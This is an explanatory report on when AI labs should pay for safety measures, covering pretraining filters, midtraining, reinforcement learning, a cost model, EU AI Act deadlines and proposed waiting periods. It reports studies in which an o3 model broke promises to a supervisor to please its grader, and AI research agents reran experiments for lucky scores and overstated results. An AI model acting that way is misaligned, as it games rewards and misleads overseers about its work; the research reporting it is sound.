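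One possible explanation is that both sets of documents made the model more aware of alignment as a subject, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may have come too late in training. Minder and colleagues' results make the timing explanation plausible, since their midtraining-only version didn't improve the choices in dilemmas either. But nobody has published a test of early pretraining measures followed by reinforcement learning at a frontier lab's scale.

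Baines and colleagues also found that charter midtraining had weaker effects when followed by reinforcement learning. In one model that answered without reasoning first, it raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when the team fine-tuned the model on examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

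One risk of reinforcement learning is that the model learns to seek high marks from the grader, the program that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each version of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents stating that the grader rewards honesty, while OpenAI's leaders want the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, in a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool.

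| Version of the model | Broke its promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more than the early version's on what it believed about the grader. On 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on average, even on trivial choices such as which quotation marks to use, although the trend was weak or uncertain on some tests.

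This is evidence that a model's behavior can change substantially after pretraining, so a good result at the end of pretraining may not describe the finished model. It doesn't show that early safety measures fail, because the run included none. Højmark and colleagues also warn that this tendency may be hard to remove afterwards. A tendency to please the grader and a tendency to do what the developer intends produce the same answers whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so further training can't favor one over the other. That would be a reason to prevent the tendency to please the grader before or during reinforcement learning, but the study didn't test prevention.

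Late safety training can also have broad benefits and isn't always superficial. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behavior.

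Early and late training can also work together. Anthropic midtrained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the behavior it wanted, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. At every amount of fine-tuning, the midtrained models misbehaved less than models that were only fine-tuned. Midtraining also greatly reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed to achieve the same result.

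### Which studies measured cost?

Most of this research tests how well a safety measure works, and some tests how long the effect lasts, but very little tests how much the measure costs.

| Study | Information about cost | Later training used to test durability |
|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Scores on ability tests | Fine-tuning on school mathematics |
| Minder and colleagues | 0.55% more training text; ability tests | 60,000 chemistry examples |
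| Tice and colleagues | About 20,000 chip-hours per model; ability tests | Standard post-training without reinforcement learning |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Up to 0.83% more computing; ability tests | Up to 10,000 steps of deliberate tampering |
| Baines and colleagues | Amount of training text | Conflicting examples; reinforcement learning |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Amount of training text; ability tests | 5,000 unrelated examples |
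| OpenAI | Amount of training text; ability tests | Reasoning training with reinforcement learning |

Only O'Brien and colleagues calculate the total compute a safety measure requires, and none of these studies reports a retrofit multiple. The multiples of 121 and 8 for filtering, and the ratio of less than one-fifth for Tice and colleagues' documents, are rough calculations from the studies' figures. They differ so much partly because repeating a filter means training the whole model again, while a lab can add documents to a base model it already has.

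The published figures also leave out staff time and failed experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as potentially expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback. In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents with false information about dangerous biology, but the documents often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. A lab that makes a mistake like this in midtraining can go back to a saved model and try again, but a lab that makes it at the start of pretraining may not find out until it has spent most of the training budget.

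### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments are mostly far smaller than those frontier labs sell, and the measured effects don't grow or shrink predictably with model size. Minder and colleagues found that the early start gave a lead of only 4 points on the dilemmas at 1.7 billion parameters, but 19 points in a larger model. The larger lead is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since the larger model was also trained on five times as much text. In OpenAI's follow-up, however, effects that looked large in Tice and colleagues' models mostly disappeared in a model with more demanding post-training.

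Small differences between conditions deserve little weight at any model size, because Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once per condition and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources for repeated runs. The gap between 13.2 percent for early documents and 15.2 percent for late ones could easily be due to chance. The fall from 90 to 13 percent in the charter experiment is much harder to attribute to chance, and the same sensitivity to conflicting examples appeared in models of 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters.

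Small models also limit what researchers can test. Tice and colleagues had to use short questions with two possible answers because their models couldn't carry out long tasks with tools. Minder and colleagues measured the probability their models gave each option because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. Choosing the honest option in a test question is weak evidence of what an agent will do over several hours of work. The charter-trained model, for example, endorsed its rules and then broke them.

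Small experiments are more useful for finding out how a measure can fail. For example, a lab can learn from them that it should retest a model after harmless fine-tuning, or that filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using a passage in its context. Frontier labs also use far more reinforcement learning than any of the pretraining studies did. Minder and colleagues note that some labs already use about as much computing for it as for pretraining, which gives later training much more opportunity to change what the model learned earlier.

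The compute needed for filtering at larger scale is easier to predict than the protection it would give. Training compute rises with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, while a given filter's compute rises only with the number of tokens. If a lab used O'Brien and colleagues' filter on the same text for a model ten times as large, the filter's share of the compute would fall from 0.83 percent to about 0.08 percent. A frontier lab might want a larger and more accurate filter, but even one that needed ten times as much compute would use only about 0.83 percent of the total. The protection may not carry over as well, because frontier models often work as agents that can search the web, where they may find much of what the filter removed.

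## How an AI lab can decide when to pay

A lab has to choose which safety measures to pay for before its next training run starts, so it can't wait for experiments at frontier scale. It can still decide in a fixed order, using rough estimates and recording what would change its mind. The lab first lists the possible measures, judges how embedded each one is in the system, and finds out when it would next rebuild that part. It then estimates whether it will need the measure, how well a version built now would fit that need, what adding it later would cost, and what harm could occur in the meantime. Finally, it decides whether to build the measure now, prepare the system so that it can be added later, or wait.

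### Listing the measures

Each entry on the list should include a harm, a safety measure and a stage of development. A team can estimate the cost of removing documents about dangerous pathogens from the pretraining data, but not the cost of a goal as vague as "make the model safer."

The list should also include different measures against the same harm, because some may substitute for others. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. The precautions it suggests include cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting who can use it and detecting abuse. The provider can choose among these measures, which come from nearly every stage of development.

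This step usually goes wrong because people list what their own team could build. If almost every entry belongs to post-training, for example, the lab probably didn't ask the people who prepare the data. An incident involving a harm that isn't on the list is a more serious sign that the step went wrong.

### Judging how embedded each measure is

For each safety measure, the lab should ask what it would have to redo if it added the measure after release. If the lab plans to publish the model's weights, it should count only the protections built into them.

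A safety measure can involve more work than its name suggests. "A little more safety training", for example, can alter behavior that has nothing to do with safety. A lab can check for this by making a small change to a finished model and recording everything it has to run again. If a day of extra training leads to three weeks of tests and repairs, the measure is more embedded in the model than it looked.

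### Finding the next replacement date

A lab should time its decision by when it next rebuilds the part of the system that contains the safety measure. For a data filter, that is the start of the next pretraining run, which may come several product launches later if those products share a base model. The lab has to decide early enough to have the measure ready by then, so a filter that takes three months to build needs a decision at least three months before the run.

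A replacement model can arrive later than planned. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as part of an effort to slow the development of more powerful models. If a flaw in a current base model does $1 million of harm a week and only a new base will remove it, a six-week delay adds $6 million of harm. A pause that makes the next model safer can therefore raise the cost of leaving a flaw in the current one.

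A lab should doubt any replacement date that has already moved twice. It should also recalculate if a planned new base turns into another variant of the old one, because every measure postponed until the new base will be delayed further.

### Making the estimates

The lab needs the same four quantities that the highway agency needed in the earlier decision rule: the chance that the measure will be needed (*p*), the chance that an early version will be the right one (*q*), the cost of acting later, and the harm done in the meantime (*H*).

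A lab can reasonably base its first estimate of *p* on incidents with earlier models. To estimate *q*, it can check how many of its past measures still worked a year later. It can also test the measure on small models, as long as it repeats the tests after the later training stages, which can undo the effects of earlier ones. The late cost should include staff time, new tests and the chance that a patch fails. The lab should estimate *H* for everyone affected and record separately how much of that harm it would bear itself.

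Estimates of the need for a safety measure tend to be too high when they come from people who want it and too low when they come from people with a launch date to meet. A patch also looks better than it is if the team tests it only on the attacks that prompted it. Having two people estimate separately can expose some of these biases. If their figures differ by a factor of ten, the lab should run the calculation with both, and spend money on a better estimate only if the results lead to different decisions.

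Written estimates also let the lab check its accuracy later. Suppose it gave each of 20 measures a 10 percent chance of proving necessary, so that it expected to need about two. If it ended up needing eight, its next estimates of *p* should be higher.

### Building in, making ready or waiting

The lab should build the measure in if the expected saving exceeds the cost. If building it in looks too expensive, a make-ready provision may be worthwhile. For example, the team could label suspicious documents without removing them, save copies of the unfinished model, or prepare tests for a patch it may never need.

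Otherwise the lab should wait, but set a trigger for acting and reserve a budget. The trigger should be an event that two people would agree had happened, such as outside testers getting dangerous instructions in more than one of every 1,000 attempts, or a decision to publish the weights. The lab should also name the person who must act and set a deadline.

Without these, a lab that waits may never pay. One sign is that staff argue about whether the trigger has been met, or raise the threshold after a bad test result. Another is that the money isn't available when the lab needs it, as happened with Washington's culverts.

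### An illustrative example

All the figures in this example are invented. A lab can filter dangerous material out of its pretraining data for $2 million. It estimates a 30 percent chance that it will need the protection and an 80 percent chance that the filter is the right design.

If the lab doesn't filter and the need arises, it tries a patch that costs $1 million and holds 40 percent of the time. If the patch fails, the lab waits for its next pretraining run, pays $2 million for filtering then, and counts the harm until that run as *H*. The wait is short, so the example leaves out discounting. In millions of dollars:

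*cost if the need arises = 1 + 0.6 × (2 + H) = 2.2 + 0.6H*

*expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × (2.2 + 0.6H) = 0.66 + 0.18H*

If the lab filters now, it pays $2 million for certain. There is also a 6 percent chance (0.3 × 0.2) that it needs protection and has the wrong filter, in which case it faces the same later costs:

*expected cost of building in = 2 + 0.06 × (2.2 + 0.6H) = 2.13 + 0.036H*

Building safety in early is cheaper than adding it later when *H* is more than about $10 million. The next table shows how far that threshold moves when one assumption changes.

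| Change to the example | Build in if H exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | $10 million |
| Chance of need is 10% instead of 30% | $38 million |
| Chance of need is 60% | $3 million |
| Chance of the right design is 40% instead of 80% | $24 million |
| Patch holds 80% of the time instead of 40% | $35 million |
| Patch and later filter cost half as much | $12 million |

The price of the late measures matters least here, so the lab would learn more by testing whether its patches hold than by getting a more exact quote for them. The calculation also counts the next run's filter as a cost of waiting, although a lab that filters now would probably filter next time too. Without that cost, the threshold rises to about $12 million.

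Now suppose the lab could spend $300,000 preparing tests and training examples for the patch, which would raise the patch's chance of holding from 40 to 70 percent. The table compares the three choices, in millions of dollars.

| Interim harm (H) | Wait | Make ready | Build in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| 50 | 9.66 | 5.28 | 3.93 |

Making ready is the cheapest choice when *H* is between about $1.3 million and $25 million. A lab that considered only filtering and waiting would miss this option, even though it costs much less than either at the value of *H* where those two cost the same.

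If the lab decides to wait, it should reserve more than the expected cost. Assuming no interim harm, waiting costs $660,000 on average, but that average includes the 70 percent of cases in which the lab pays nothing. If the need arises and the patch fails, the lab will need $3 million.

The result changes completely if the lab can't wait for its next scheduled run. Suppose a failed patch forces it to retrain the model immediately for $200 million, plus $2 million for the filter, and there is no interim harm. Waiting then has an expected cost of about $36.7 million, compared with $9.3 million for filtering early. With no interim harm, filtering early is worthwhile if the chance that a failed patch would force immediate retraining is more than about 5 percent.

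### Will safety become cheaper?

The example assumes that a late measure costs about what it would cost today. One argument for waiting is that safety research will make late measures cheaper or better.

Writers on the safety tax sometimes distinguish problems that can be solved once from ongoing ones. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of sending data over a noisy line, and engineers have applied them cheaply ever since. Computer security is an ongoing problem because each new system gives attackers something new to exploit. Many problems fall in between, with a large early expense followed by a smaller permanent one.

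A $10 million research project that solves a safety problem for good would add 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion one. If the problem instead continues and always takes 10 percent of development spending, the lab would spend $100 million on it for the larger model. Paying for work on a continuing problem years ahead gains a lab little, because much of that work will be out of date by the time it is needed. If the problem has a lasting solution, a lab can save money by waiting until someone finds it, but the solution will come later if every lab waits.

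AI systems may eventually do much of this research. If they automate safety research quickly, the same protection will cost less. If they automate research on capabilities first, labs will have more powerful systems to make safe but no better methods for doing so. That order is plausible because a program can easily score a model's performance on mathematics, while nobody has an equally reliable score for whether its intentions are good. On this view, the safety tax may peak when AI is somewhat more capable than people, and fall later as research catches up. A lab that waited for it to fall would go through the most dangerous period with too little protection.

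To test how close AI is to doing this kind of research, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, examined whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the published method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

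GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and it apparently did so by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by luck, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that already knew the published method still failed to match it.

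The misleading write-ups matter at least as much for safety budgets as the low scores. If people have to check every result, automated research saves much less than you would expect from the price of computing. Safety research would be harder to check than this task, which had a clear numerical score.

But the experiment tested only one kind of invention, and much useful safety work requires less originality. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the same model training a smaller one from a fairly loose instruction, and reports that OpenAI's researchers use it throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. AI that is poor at inventing methods might still make it much cheaper to write test cases, label documents or adapt an existing filter. Owen and Bye also note that progress has been exceptionally fast,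 and that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

A lab can therefore reasonably expect routine safety work to get cheaper. But in the example, halving the price of late measures raises the threshold only from $10 million to $12 million. Automated research would strengthen the case for waiting much more if it produced patches that keep working, but there is less evidence for that.

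### When to do safety research

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord considered a similar question about work to prevent human extinction and similar disasters, though not about a company's training budget. His main argument for waiting was that we are "nearsighted with respect to time." Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger, that the method was wrong, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

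Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Finding out that a plan is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before everyone has followed it. Training staff and recruiting researchers let people do more work later, and Ord thought this could make an hour of early effort ten times as valuable. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

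A lab following this advice would first pay for things it can use in many ways, such as good tests, clean records of its data and people who know how to run safety experiments. These resemble make-ready provisions. The lab would wait to build detailed defenses against a particular danger until it understood that danger better, but start early enough to finish them in time.

The case for delay was stronger when Ord made it. The median expert in the survey Ord cites gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which left 25 years or more. Twelve of those years have passed, and labs now expect AI to take over much of their research soon. Researchers can now see the problems more clearly and, with less time left, have less to gain by waiting to understand them better.

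Ord added a postscript about an argument for early work from Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the same Oxford institute. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows when a danger will arrive, that each additional unit of work reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that more people will work on the problem in the future. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each person's work will matter more.

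An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive in two years, when 10 units of safety work have been done, or in ten years, when 100 have been done, and that an extra unit is worth 1/10 in the first case and 1/100 in the second. A unit of work done now helps in both cases, so its average value is 0.055. That is 11 times the value of a unit done in year five, which helps only if the danger comes late and so averages 0.005.

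*Allocating risk mitigation across time* applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that people may be spending too little on preparing for dangerous AI that comes soon. Even if that is unlikely, there would be no time to make up for the shortfall if it happened. Ord's point about nearsightedness still applies. In the example, if the early unit were only a tenth as likely to address the right problem, its advantage would almost disappear.

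A lab should test whether its plan would work if a safety measure were needed earlier than expected, as well as on the expected date. If a measure is planned for the next pretraining run but the current model might already need it, the lab should at least prepare a patch for the current model.

### Why a lab may wait longer than it should

A lab can make every estimate correctly and still choose the wrong time to pay from society's point of view, because it doesn't bear all of the harm. Suppose *H* in the earlier example is $30 million and the lab expects to bear a fifth of it, $6 million, through lawsuits and lost business.

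| Whose costs count? | Wait | Build in |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's | $1.7 million | $2.3 million |
| Everyone's | $6.1 million | $3.2 million |

The lab saves about $600,000 by waiting, but society as a whole, including the lab, loses about $2.8 million. The lab would choose to filter only if it bore at least a third of the harm.

Competition widens the gap. Suppose that filtering also delays the model's release by a few days and costs the lab $3 million in sales. Even if the lab bore all of the harm, it would filter only if *H* were more than about $31 million, instead of $10 million. Society would lose much less than the lab, since most of the customers it lost would buy from a competitor.

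Incentives can also occasionally make a lab too cautious. A lab that fears an embarrassing incident might pay for a filter that prevents little real harm, or block so many harmless requests that its users lose more than anyone gains.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom on safety. He hopes Anthropic can start a race to the top instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practices. This would work best for practices that outsiders can see, since job candidates may never hear about a filter on pretraining data unless the lab publishes it.

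Another response is to make labs pay for more of the harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei supports holding AI companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, but says that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent a $30 million harm if a court can trace it to the company's model. It works much less well for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, because nobody can collect the rest.

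Labs can also reduce the competitive penalty by using expensive protection only where it matters most. If a safer way of running a model costs 100 times as much but the lab needs it for only 0.1 percent of tasks, it adds about 10 percent to the total cost. This works for measures that a lab can apply to some tasks and not others, such as extra monitoring. It doesn't work for changes to pretraining data, which affect every task unless the lab trains a second model.

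### How EU law treats models already in use

A legal deadline can make a lab pay for safety when its own incentives would not. The European Union's AI Act gives existing models more time to comply than new ones, and in some cases exempts them from the hardest changes.

Since August 2, 2025, EU law has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. For the most advanced models, these duties include notifying regulators and reporting serious incidents. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties.

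The guidelines don't always require a company to retrain an older model or make it unlearn something. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a company is excused if doing so is impossible, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that data would be a disproportionate burden. Another law firm, Orrick, notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the company must disclose and justify the missing information. These exceptions resemble the grandfathering of older bridges.

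The exemption may matter less for AI because labs withdraw their models quickly. OpenAI, for example, plans to withdraw GPT-4o seven months before the deadline for older models. Models with published weights are the main exception.

The law is more lenient toward existing "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The main requirements for new ones start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market by then has to meet them only if its provider significantly changes its design afterward, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. Existing systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

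A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new requirements take effect can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to release a system just before the deadline and then avoid changing it. As with old power plants, a provider might delay even a useful safety improvement if it would count as a significant change.

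Some rules give existing systems little time to comply. Companies whose systems generated images, audio, video or text before August 2, 2026 had four months, until December 2, to start marking the output as artificial. The ban on nonconsensual sexual images has no exemption for older systems. A provider can often meet these rules with filters and other changes outside the model, so a short deadline may not require retraining.

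### Amodei's proposed waiting period

The EU rules concern what a model does once it is on the market. Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, 2026, also proposes a rule about how labs use new models internally, before or after release. The rule is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same with less and less human involvement.

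Amodei proposes that when a lab finishes training a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones, it should have to wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of its successors. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He also wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

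The wait would give the lab time to find a flaw while only one model needed fixing, before that model helped design the next one. The wording covers only capabilities research, so the lab could use the new model for safety research immediately. This might ease the worry that AI will speed up capabilities research before safety research. A government power to block models would also change the earlier calculation, because it raises the chance that a failed patch forces immediate retraining.

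Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the wait inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Critics say even 60 to 90 days is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how much the rule would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delay is small because researchers would keep working with the best model they were already allowed to use, only slightly less capable than the new one. The next table includes Lifland's estimates for two other milestones.

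| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Both analyses use forecasting models from Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, so neither confirms the other. Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges. His longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

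These figures also measure only delay. A 60-day wait that let outside testers find a serious flaw could be valuable even if it hardly changed the date of superintelligence. Its value depends on how long the tests and repairs take. If finding and fixing a flaw takes two months, a 14-day wait will usually end before the lab can fix it.

The larger disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but the modeled delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants labs to pause research on more capable AI while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.
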